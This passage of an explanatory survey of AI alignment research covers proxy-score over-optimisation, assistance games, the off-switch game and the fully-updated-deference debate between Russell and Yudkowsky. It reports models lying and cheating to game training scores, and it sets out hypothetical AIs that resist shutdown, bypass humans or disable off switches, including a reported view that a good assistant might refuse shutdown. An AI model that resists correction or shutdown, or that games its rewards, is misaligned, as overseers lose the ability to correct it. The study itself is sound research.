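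*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) cites anecdotal reports from users that models trained heavily on checkable tasks lie and cheat more than earlier models. Some early training programs contained bugs that rewarded cheating, and developers can fix those bugs. Byrnes expects better tests to reduce the lying and cheating but doubts they would eliminate it.

### When a small error stays small

An inaccurate score can still be safe to maximise if its error is small for everything the AI could do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes such an error from one that is small only on tested cases.

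Suppose an AI picks the option with the highest score, and every score is within 1 point of the option's true value. If the best option is worth 8, it scores at least 7, so the option the AI picks must also score at least 7 and be worth at least 6. The AI can therefore lose at most 2 points, twice the largest error, however hard it searches.

Tests on typical outputs cannot establish such a limit, because optimisation leads the AI to produce unusual ones. In the earlier example of the three evenings, the sentence count matched the person's judgement exactly for an evening alone and for dinner with friends, but differed from it by 1,100 for forced repetition.

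### Things the score leaves out

Even a score that measures some things perfectly can be harmful if it leaves others out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of all four, but the score includes only the first two. The four compete for users' limited attention, which the example represents by capping the sum of their squares at 100.

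| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The starting values here are invented. At first, the AI helps by improving things the system had neglected. It then keeps taking attention from diversity and well-being until nothing is left of either, and true utility ends up lower than at the start.

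In the table, the loss is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions, maximising any fixed score that omits something will eventually make people worse off by any amount one cares to name. The main conditions are:

- Everything people care about draws on shared resources, so an AI can keep increasing some things only by reducing others.
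- At least one omitted thing can fall far enough to outweigh the gains.
- Pushing the world too far in any direction eventually makes it either impossible or undesirable.

The third condition holds, for example, if further gains matter less and less compared with the resources they use. The theorem does not apply if the AI stops early, or if the things left out of the score don't compete with the things in it.

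One repair is to forbid the AI to change anything the score omits. Under that restriction, a higher score means higher utility. But the AI would need a way to identify the omitted things, and the designers left them out because they could not list or measure them all.

Another fix is to update the score regularly. In the model, the designers include in the score whatever people care about most at that moment, let the AI improve it for a while, and then choose again. This guarantees progress if the AI does not waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. Collecting new ratings during training is roughly equivalent, but it helps only if raters notice what the AI has neglected.

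### Rare but enormous errors

The size of the rarest errors may matter more than the size of a typical one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a score as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. It compares light-tailed errors, where extreme values are very rare, with heavy-tailed errors, where they are far more common.

Suppose a chatbot gives a certain worthless answer one time in a million, and that answer gets a score of 1,000,000 because of an error. If training makes the chatbot give that answer one time in a thousand, its average score rises by about 1,000. The KL divergence from the original chatbot is only about 0.006, because 99.9% of the time the chatbot behaves almost exactly as before. A penalty on divergence would hardly discourage this change, even though it makes the chatbot no more useful.

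Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can raise its average score by any amount in this way, with arbitrarily little divergence. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and there is no upper limit to how good an answer can be, gradually relaxing the penalty makes the answers better without limit.

They tested two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests that the errors have light tails too. They also searched for strange strings of text that one of the models would score highly. Using the best of these strings 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, with a divergence of 13.35, about the same as from choosing the best of 1.7 million ordinary answers. But they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so they cannot rule out worse errors.

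Optimizing a score can fail even when its errors are light-tailed, if those errors depend on the quality of the answer. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the score is exactly right for very good and very bad answers but unreliable for mediocre ones. The highest scores then go to overrated mediocre answers. They think this kind of dependence may explain why the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

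Researchers have used such models to define different strengths of Goodhart's law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law "weak" if pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, and "strong" if it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a "benign" version, in which the goal keeps improving even though the measure no longer distinguishes well between the best options.

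Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that errors are independent of quality. If both follow bell curves, then at high scores:

extra quality per extra point of score = (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

Here *a* is how much quality varies, *b* is how much the error varies, and *c* is the covariance between them. The covariance is positive if the score tends to be too high for good answers, and negative if it tends to be too high for bad ones.

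| *a* | *b* | *c* | Extra quality per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.25 |

In the first two cases, answers with higher scores are better, although quality rises less than the score does. In the third, answers with higher scores are worse, which could happen if the worst advice came with the most flattery. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this case by assuming that quality varies more than the error does. They show separately that a heavy-tailed error can drive quality to its minimum if the largest errors occur on the worst answers.

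Developers can prevent enormous errors by capping the score, but the AI will then ignore any real differences above the cap. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading program that would have no reason to take huge gains or losses into account.

### How much information a safe score needs

Marklund and colleagues ask how much a score must reveal about its designers' preferences before a highly capable AI can safely maximise it. In simplified notation, their answer is:

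bits needed ≥ *D* / *p*

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *D* grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer among those an AI with an arbitrary goal would produce. *p* is the chance that a capable AI could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. The designers do not know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the score has to be accurate for a great many of them.

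Suppose the best possible outcome is worth 1, the designers require an average of at least 0.5, and an arbitrary goal would give them about 0.01. *D* is then about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the score needs at least 2.3 billion bits. Each comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so even the 300,000 comparisons in the largest experiment by Aouad and colleagues would provide far too few bits.

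The result depends on the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues also consider an AI that generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. They argue that this would help little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. But people's preferences have patterns that extend well beyond such groups. For example, someone who objects to one kind of injury will probably object to most others. The bits also need not come from ratings, because a reward model built from a language model starts with a great deal of information from human writing.

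Marklund and colleagues prove that with any amount of information, however small, some score and some level of optimisation will give better results than having no AI, provided the default ways of acting are not all equally good. This agrees with the early rise in the gold score, but developers can't use it to work out when to stop optimising.

### Whether language models supply the missing function

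In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that language models have learned so much about people that they may already have solved part of the problem of defining human values. He was arguing against researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky had imagined a genie who grants a person's wish for their mother to be far from a burning building by throwing her out of it. Barnett observed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generally did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions.

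Barnett accepted that MIRI had always expected advanced AI to understand human values. But an AI that understood them might still lie or stay silent, whereas people could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and get a usable answer. A short program that asked a language model this question could therefore serve as the missing function, with judgement about as good as an ordinary person's. Barnett did not claim that this would make an AI care about the answers.

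Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to struggle to predict "what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". He thinks the hard part is getting human values into the AI's preferences and not just its predictions, because those values are complicated and unlikely to end up there by chance.

Another critic pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short program, and that nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger would be slow and lack context, while a language model could be part of the AI's own reasoning.

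The two sides also mean different things by "human values". Barnett means the judgements that ordinary people make, and argues that Yudkowsky's story about the burning building set the same standard. Barnett's critics often mean what people would conclude after ideal reflection, which nobody can check by comparing a chatbot's answers with a survey.

Chatbots' sensible answers are good evidence for Barnett's claim about ordinary cases, but much weaker evidence for his further claim that a solution to the problem would be a function that designers could hypothetically connect to a maximiser to get a benevolent AI. The over-optimisation experiments show that a learned judge can match the judgements it was trained on when answers are typical, but fail on answers selected for the high scores it gives them. Those judges were small, and larger ones did better, so a leading language model might withstand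 much more optimisation. But matching ordinary human judgement would not be enough, because people are also swayed by flattery.

None of these experiments shows whether an AI would adopt the judge's values as its own. Byrnes argues that today's models behave well mainly because they learned to imitate human writing. He illustrates this with guesses about a model's chance of producing a difficult proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after imitation, 1% after training on ratings and 30% after training on checkable tasks. Imitation would then account for 47 of the roughly 49 tenfold increases. If Byrnes is right, a chatbot's good behaviour is little evidence of how an AI would behave if it learned mainly by maximising a score, and it becomes less reassuring as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

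One critic in the discussion opposes letting a language model's predictions of what people say about morality govern a superintelligence. The critic would prefer goals such as having little impact on the world or being corrigible, meaning willing to be corrected or shut down, but argues that language models cannot supply them because people do not hold these values and so the training data lacks them. Another participant replies that people do write about both ideas, so designers could use a language model's knowledge of them to define an AI's goals, at least roughly. If so, a language model might help designers limit what an AI may do, even if its judgement of outcomes were not safe to maximise.

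## An AI that is uncertain about human preferences and learns them

A reward model gives an AI a fixed score to maximise, even if the people who supplied the ratings later regret some of them. Computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose that an AI should pursue what people prefer while remaining unsure what that is. It would treat everything people do, including reaching for its off switch, as evidence of their preferences. If this works, designers will not have to define human values correctly at the first attempt, because the AI will have a reason to accept corrections.

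### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The human's reward function determines how much they get, but the robot does not know that function at the start. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game, though some still use the original name, CIRL. In simplified notation, the AI scores a plan as follows:

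score(plan) = Σ over θ of P(θ | what the human has done) × *R*(plan, θ)

Here θ is one candidate for what the human wants, and *R* is how good the plan would be if that candidate were correct. The formula resembles Dewey's, but assistance games also specify where the probabilities come from. A prior gives each candidate a probability before the AI has observed anything, and a human model predicts how a person with each goal would act. The human model has to include an error model, because the AI cannot tell preferences from mistakes by behaviour alone.

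In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the AI assumes that people act as if they were alone, whereas in an assistance game people can also teach it. A baker working alone would shape a loaf as fast as possible, but might slow down and repeat the difficult fold for a robot apprentice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best behaviour for someone working alone may not be best for the pair.

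In an assistance game, the AI's reward depends on the human's real goal, not their approval. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues point out in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that this removes an incentive for deception. A chatbot that praises a bad plan for a bakery may get a high rating from the person who wrote it, but in an assistance game it would lose reward when the bakery failed. The AI also has a reason to ask when it is unsure. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the game to language-model assistants that ask users clarifying questions.

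### The off-switch game

In 1951, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues showed how uncertainty about human preferences could remove that reason.

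In their game, the AI has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan without giving the human a chance to stop it. It can announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose an AI could sign a lease for the man who wants to open a bakery. The lease is worth 10 to him if it suits him and −10 if it doesn't. He knows which, but the AI only thinks there is a 60% chance that it suits him. Signing immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because he will approve a good lease and switch the AI off if the lease is bad. More generally, if the human always decides correctly:

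gain from waiting = the smaller of P(good) × average benefit if good and P(bad) × average harm if bad

This is the gain from waiting over the AI's next best option. For the lease, it is the smaller of 6 and 4, which is 4. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks the plan could turn out well or badly.

The AI waits because it can learn something about the lease from the man's decision. It would gain nothing by exposing itself to lightning, because lightning is as likely to interrupt a good plan as a bad one.

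People also make mistakes, which gives the AI less reason to wait. The table shows what happens if the man makes the wrong decision 10% of the time.

| AI's confidence that the lease is good | Sign immediately | Wait, if he is never wrong | Wait, if he is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | **6** | **5** |
| 95% | **9** | **9.5** | 8.5 |
| 100% | **10** | **10** | 9 |

Bold marks the best choice for each kind of man. Signing is in bold where it is best for the man who errs. At 95% confidence, the AI signs without asking the man who errs, because he is wrong more often than the AI is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

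An AI that learns human preferences will therefore become less willing to accept correction from people who make mistakes. Designers could make it underestimate how much it knows, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty makes the AI less useful, especially when it has many options.

Some choices only look like mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers someone who has to choose between two options they cannot compare, and who may choose one today and the other tomorrow. This looks irrational to an AI that expects a complete ranking, so the paper would let people leave such options unranked.

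Spizzirri raises a more basic objection, that an AI can be uncertain about which utility function a person has without ever doubting that they have one. If some values have no common measure, every utility function the AI is considering is wrong, and watching the person for longer will not add a better one.

### When the AI knows what the human knows

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption. In their example, an AI has code meant to delete files from a person's computer. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the AI knows which version the code works with. There are two possible versions, and all four combinations are equally likely.

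| Operating system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the person's best response is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the AI runs old code immediately and waits only when the code is new, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. An AI whose goals exactly match the person's will therefore sometimes bypass a perfectly rational person.

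Garber and colleagues prove that an AI never needs to defer to a human if it has all of the human's information, and that it can always defer to a rational human who has all of its information. When neither has all of the other's information, giving the human more information or the AI less can make the AI defer less often, so designers cannot count on either change to make it more obedient.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* also finds that deference is highly sensitive to the assumptions of the game, but suggests that nearly corrigible behaviour might still prevent the worst outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another limitation of their model, which is that the human's decision about the switch is the AI's only source of information about its goal. If the AI had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

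### The problem of fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's "problem of fully updated deference" is that an AI may do exactly this. An AI has fully updated when it has taken in all the evidence it can get. Suppose it has three candidate utility functions, each with probability 1/3. In the example Astral Codex Ten uses, people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The best result the AI could achieve under the correct candidate is worth 1, and a result designed for one candidate is worth 0 under the others. Its programmers now want to switch it off, and it compares three options:

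1. It can act on one guess. The guess has a one in three chance of being right, so this is worth 0.33.
2. It can let the humans switch it off and decide what to do. The AI believes that they know which candidate is correct and will pursue it, but less capably than it could. Suppose this is worth 0.6.
3. It can stay on, observe people until it knows which candidate is correct, and then optimise for that one. Suppose this is worth 0.95, allowing for some delay and a small chance of error.

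If the AI had only the first two options, it would let the humans switch it off, which is the argument for making it uncertain. But the third option is better than the second by 0.35, so the AI has a reason to keep itself running even while it is unsure, because it can foresee that it will learn more. It may ask people which colour they like, but only so that it knows what to make once they can no longer stop it.

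If one of the candidates is correct, people benefit from the AI's resistance because they get 0.95 instead of 0.6. The resistance is dangerous if all three are wrong. Suppose people care little about stationery and could achieve 0.7 of what they really value if the AI let them decide.

| Option | Value according to the AI | Value to people if all three candidates are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Act on one guess | 0.33 | 0 |
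| Let humans decide | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Observe, then optimise | **0.95** | 0 |

The AI still chooses the last option. It fills the universe with red paperclips, a perverse optimum, and resists people's attempts to stop it. Observing people cannot prevent this, because the evidence only shifts probability among the three candidates. Its programmers' protests may persuade it to make red paperclips instead of blue ones, but not to question whether people want paperclips or staples at all.

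### Uncertainty that the AI cannot resolve

In the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, one participant agrees that uncertainty about a utility function matters only while the AI has something left to learn. Designers might therefore try to keep the AI permanently uncertain by ensuring that no observation could show which candidate function is correct.

Like the AI that can never find out who shot Kennedy, this one would behave as if it had a fixed utility function, and it would lose its reason to defer. The second option was worth 0.6 only because the AI expected people to pursue whichever candidate was correct. If they do that, the AI can learn from their behaviour which candidate is correct. If they would behave the same way whichever candidate was correct, the AI can do what they would have done, or find something that scores better on average.

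Suppose the only candidates for what humans value are paperclips and staples. Filling half the universe with each might be worth 0.5 under either candidate. People left to themselves would probably make far fewer of both, so the AI has no reason to let them decide.

To defer reliably, the AI would have to believe that its own reasoning will lead to the wrong goal even after it has considered all the evidence, including people's attempt to switch it off. Yudkowsky sees no obvious way to build in such a belief, because an AI that takes the attempt into account will normally correct its goal and then trust the corrected goal. The designers also could not easily replace the rule by which the AI learns, because it would judge the replacement by its existing rule and resist it, much as an AI with a fixed goal would resist a new goal.

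### The exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky

In October 2022, Alexander explained the problem on Astral Codex Ten and published replies from Russell and Yudkowsky. Alexander thought their disagreement depended on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct.

Russell objected that the paperclip example depends on an absurd prior, which assigns zero probability to everything except a few kinds of office supplies, so the AI can never learn the truth. With a broader prior, he argued, the AI would learn gradually, and in the meantime it would act cautiously and ask permission. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can stop learning while it is still uncertain, once it would lose more by gathering further evidence than it would gain. He believes that with any learning rule people currently know how to state, the AI's average utility function would still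 be far from human values at that point, and maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

Russell is right that no sensible designer would use the prior in the example. But the AI needs both the truth among its candidates and a model of humans that lets it interpret the evidence correctly. Without such a model, more evidence may only make the AI more confident of a mistake, as with the woman who gives in to cake.

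They also discussed how accurate the AI's goal has to be. Alexander had written that the AI would resist being shut down even if its utility function differed from the true one by only 0.1%. Russell answered that people would then still get at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve by themselves.

Whether Russell's conclusion follows depends on what the 0.1% measures. It follows if the outcome the AI ranks highest is worth 99.9% as much to people as the best possible one, but not if the AI's definition of human values is only 99.9% complete, because the missing part might be essential.

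Alexander had also argued that assistance games only move the problem up a level, since designers must specify the rules for learning preferences and get those right the first time. Russell compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down an algorithm and proving it correct is progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that looking for a correct learning rule is progress towards an AI that people could safely leave in charge. He objected that it is no progress towards an AI that people can switch off, because an AI with a faulty learning rule would defend the faulty result.

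The comparison with square roots supports Russell's position less than it seems to, because anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, but there is no comparable test for a proposed account of human values.

Russell's remaining objection was about the AI's option to keep observing. In the off-switch game, this is a plan like any other, so the AI should announce it and wait unless it is certain that people will agree. They might object if, for example, the AI was blocking a railway line while observing. Russell saw no problem with observation that is guaranteed to be harmless.

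But the theorem assumes that people press the switch only when this is best according to the correct candidate. If people press it because all the candidates are wrong, the AI will think they are making a mistake, like the toddler in the car, because every candidate implies that they would be better off letting it continue.

According to a doctoral student at Russell's centre, an informal survey of researchers there found that two-thirds agreed more with Yudkowsky than with Russell.

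### Whether a good assistant would refuse

Shah does not think refusing to be switched off is necessarily a fault. An angry toddler may wish their parents were dead, but parents who want what is best for the child will not act on that wish. An assistant that has learned someone's preferences correctly might refuse a shutdown for the same reason.

Shah also sees nothing wrong with an AI that ends up maximising a fixed goal, as long as the goal is right. He expects a well-designed assistant to take great care to learn the right goal. If it had a billion years to improve the universe, it could spend a thousand of them learning a single fact about human preferences, if the fact had more than a one in a million chance of doubling the value of the result. He does not work on assistance games mainly because he expects advanced AI to come from scaled-up deep learning, probably before anyone has good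 techniques for assigning explicit probabilities to a vast range of possible goals. Designers also do not know how to make a program produced by deep learning reason about its uncertainty as an assistance game requires. He thinks a small error in the AI's model of humans might still lead to catastrophe, but he doubts that such an error would easily make an AI approve of murder, because people provide so much evidence that they do not want to die.

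A published defence of assistance games argues more directly that Yudkowsky's objection is weak. The defence assumes that the correct utility function is among the AI's candidates. The AI might then refuse to shut down because it expects to do better than people would. If it is right, shutting it down would be bad for people. If it is wrong, it has false beliefs, perhaps because of a programming error, and such errors threaten almost any approach to AI safety. On this view, fully updated deference combines the difficulty of choosing a good prior with the effort needed to build an AI whose beliefs are accurate as well as useful, and is not a separate problem.

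Christiano accepts much of this analysis, but he thinks the objection shows that uncertainty cannot spare researchers from solving the problem of learning values, although many hoped it would. In his view, designers still need a procedure that gives the right answer in the limit of infinite data, which is the easy goal inference problem.

According to Christiano, Russell accepts that this may be hard in the limit but hopes that cognitive science can keep pace with AI. Designers would then always have a prior good enough for the AI systems of the day. Christiano finds this mostly plausible for a short period, or if AI does much of the cognitive science.

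The defence shows that a correctly designed assistant may not need an off switch. But designers want one mainly in case they have made a mistake, which the defence does not cover. One reader suggested that if designers had a prior that could learn human preferences, they could reduce the risk by letting a separate system do the learning, then inspecting the result themselves before giving it to a powerful AI. They would still need to be able to recognise a bad result.

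### Errors that the human cannot correct

An AI can be impossible to correct even when the right goal is among its candidates. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two four-block shapes. Two blocks are already stacked, and it is the person's turn. The shape the person wants requires the next block to go beside the stack. The other shape, an L, allows it to go either beside the stack or on top.

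Suppose the robot assumes that people choose blocks as if they were building alone. When the person puts a block beside the stack, the robot's probability for the correct shape rises from *b* to at most 2*b* / (1 + *b*). If *b* is 0.25, the probability rises to at most 0.4, so the robot finishes the L. The robot also finishes the L if the person puts the block on top, so the person has no move that leads to the right shape.

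Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by having the robot assume that the person is choosing blocks partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the L could have made that clearer by putting the block on top, so a block beside the stack is now strong evidence for the other shape. They prove that, in a certain class of games, this assumption lets the robot identify the goal in a single step. The assumption doesn't help if the person wants a shape the robot has never considered.

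In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes an AI that chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error in the AI's reward function turns the −50 into +54. The faulty AI therefore chooses the risky plan whatever the human advises.

The faulty AI causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average. The human cannot make up for this, since no other case is worth more than 2. An off switch does not help if the AI can decide whether to obey it, because the faulty AI still thinks that continuing is better. Carey examines several repairs:

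| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Force the AI to obey a shutdown command | The average value rises to 0.9, unless the AI can avoid situations in which people can give the command |
| Give the AI a large reward for shutting down | It shuts down even when it is working properly, so it achieves nothing |
| Compensate the AI for what it loses by shutting down | It accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch has a small cost, but avoids the switch if doing so brings a small benefit |

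Carey concludes that an off switch should depend on as little of the AI as possible. He recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can check thoroughly and that works even if the prior or the reward function is wrong. The AI must also have no incentive to remove it.

Another approach is to rank the AI's goals. Benavoli and colleagues give obedience to a shutdown command strict priority over the AI's task, so no amount of success at the task can justify disobedience. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several safety goals, including deference, above the task. It also proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are logically independent. An AI that would obey any shutdown command might still do great harm before anyone gives one. Ranking goals may make a bad definition of human values less dangerous, but designers still need one for the task itself.

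### Assistance games in Minecraft

For years, researchers had tested assistance games only on simple problems, most with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues created a much larger game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things from blocks. A human sees the plan of a house, and an AI assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. The building area measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position can hold one of ten block types, including air, so there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

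A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even the best version built only about 7% of the house. In Laidlaw and colleagues' method, AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the house and the human's next moves, and a search program uses these predictions to choose what the assistant does. With the same simulated human, this assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

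The assistant also needed a good model of human behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight models. Models that assumed people were nearly rational predicted their actions badly and built much faster than they did, while models that only imitated people predicted them well but built too slowly. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning. They used it to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like commercial ones. One learned to predict a human builder's next action. The other started from that assistant and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant.

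| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

They then tested the assistants with 16 real people. Each person built the same house five times. The first build was for practice, and in the other four they worked alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. Participants rated the imitating assistant 1.7 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, when someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed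 others like them.

These results are good evidence that an AI can learn a complicated goal by working with someone, even if its model of humans is imperfect. They do not test the objections to assistance games as a definition of human values. Participants were given an exact plan, so they knew what they wanted and could not change their minds. Any arrangement of blocks was a possible goal, so the AI's prior never excluded the true one. The AI also had no off switch to disable and no way to influence which house the person wanted.

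The experiments also did not include a full comparison with RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that raters would struggle to judge single moves, more than half of which usually just change the assistant's position. In some of their attempts to improve the standard method, they rewarded the assistant only for the correct blocks it placed itself. They warn that this creates a dangerous incentive, because the assistant might stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

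Laidlaw and colleagues hope to apply the method to language models by giving a simulated user a task that the assistant cannot see. A second language model would read the task description and judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have less reason to fool the user, but it would be maximising the second model's verdict, which could be wrong.

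## MetaEthical.AI: matching a decision algorithm to a brain

An AI in an assistance game needs a set of candidate goals and a model of how people act on them, and designers do not know how to get either exactly right. June Ku, who has a background in philosophy and programming, tried to write a definition that specifies both. Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) introduced the project, MetaEthical.AI, which assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. The AI therefore has full information from the start, and any fault in the result must come from the definition.

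Ku wrote the definition as a program in setlX, a little-known language based on set theory, partly because a compiler can check a program for errors. Ku calls the definition "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run. The project's name comes from metaethics, the study of what values are rather than which values are right. Like Yudkowsky, Ku thinks human values are too complex to list.

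The program works in four stages:

1. It finds the beliefs and preferences in each brain.
2. It works out what they are about.
3. It calculates what each person would value if they lived up to their own standards.
4. It combines the results for everyone.

### From brain cells to beliefs and preferences

A causal model, in the sense developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, consists of variables and rules for how each depends on the others. In a model of a brain, the variables might be neurons, and none of them comes labelled as a belief or a wish. The program has to find a "decision algorithm", which describes the brain in terms of degrees of belief, preferences and a way of choosing. Ku's *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019) sets out what makes one algorithm better than another:

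- It mirrors the brain, so that each brain state corresponds to a state of the algorithm and the two develop in step.
- It compresses the brain's behaviour into a short description.
- Its degrees of belief are consistent with one another and with the person's own picture of causes and effects.
- It makes the person good at getting what they want, including what they want their own values to be.
- It explains as much of the brain as possible.

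Nora is an invented woman whose brain has three cells. The cloud cell is on when she sees dark clouds, and the coat cell is on when she is wearing a waterproof coat. If the cloud cell is on and the coat cell is off, the hand cell switches on one step later and she takes her umbrella.

Two algorithms are candidates for describing Nora. In "Stay dry", she thinks rain has an 80% chance under dark clouds and a 10% chance otherwise. Getting wet is worth −10 to her and carrying an umbrella −2, and she picks the option with the higher expected value. In "Get wet", she has the same beliefs, but the values are +10 and +2, and she picks the option with the lower expected value.

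| Clouds | Coat | What Nora does | "Stay dry": take / leave | "Get wet": take / leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Takes umbrella | −2 / −8 | 2 / 8 |
| No | No | Leaves it | −2 / −1 | 2 / 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Leaves it | −2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| No | Yes | Leaves it | −2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |

The program tests whether an algorithm matches the brain by computing the decision in two ways. First, it runs the brain for one step and translates the state of the hand cell into a choice. Then it translates the states of the other two cells into beliefs and applies the algorithm to them. Both algorithms pass because the two methods give the same choice in all four rows. An algorithm in which Nora remembers yesterday's forecast would fail, because nothing in her brain changes with the forecast.

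Compression does not distinguish the two algorithms either. If Nora faced 20 kinds of weather and owned 20 garments, a list of her responses would have 400 entries, while each algorithm would need only 42 numbers: 20 chances of rain, 20 levels of protection and two values. The instructions "pick the lower" and "pick the higher" are also about equally long.

The two interpretations differ in how well Nora gets what she wants. She chooses her best option in every row under "Stay dry" and her worst under "Get wet", so the program selects "Stay dry". Philosophers call this interpretive charity, which means preferring, among the interpretations that fit, the one that makes the person most reasonable. In a separate debate about consciousness, Ku argued that interpreting a speaker as nearly always wrong requires a compelling reason when another reading would make them often right. Charity rules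 out the anti-rational planner, which Mindermann and Armstrong showed that behaviour alone cannot exclude.

But "Get wet" can pass this test if we attribute different beliefs to Nora. Suppose she enjoys getting wet, dislikes carrying things, and believes that rain soaks only people with umbrellas. Under dark clouds without a coat, taking the umbrella is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 to her, and leaving it is worth 0. Taking it is worth −1 under a clear sky and −2 with a coat. Given these beliefs and desires, she makes the best choice every time.

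Nothing in a three-cell brain rules this out. A larger brain would contain memories of dry walks under umbrellas, which would make the belief inconsistent with Nora's own picture of causes and effects. The consistency requirement therefore rules out more interpretations in a brain that stores more. The requirement to explain as much as possible prevents the program from treating the hand cell as a reflex and attributing no preferences to Nora.

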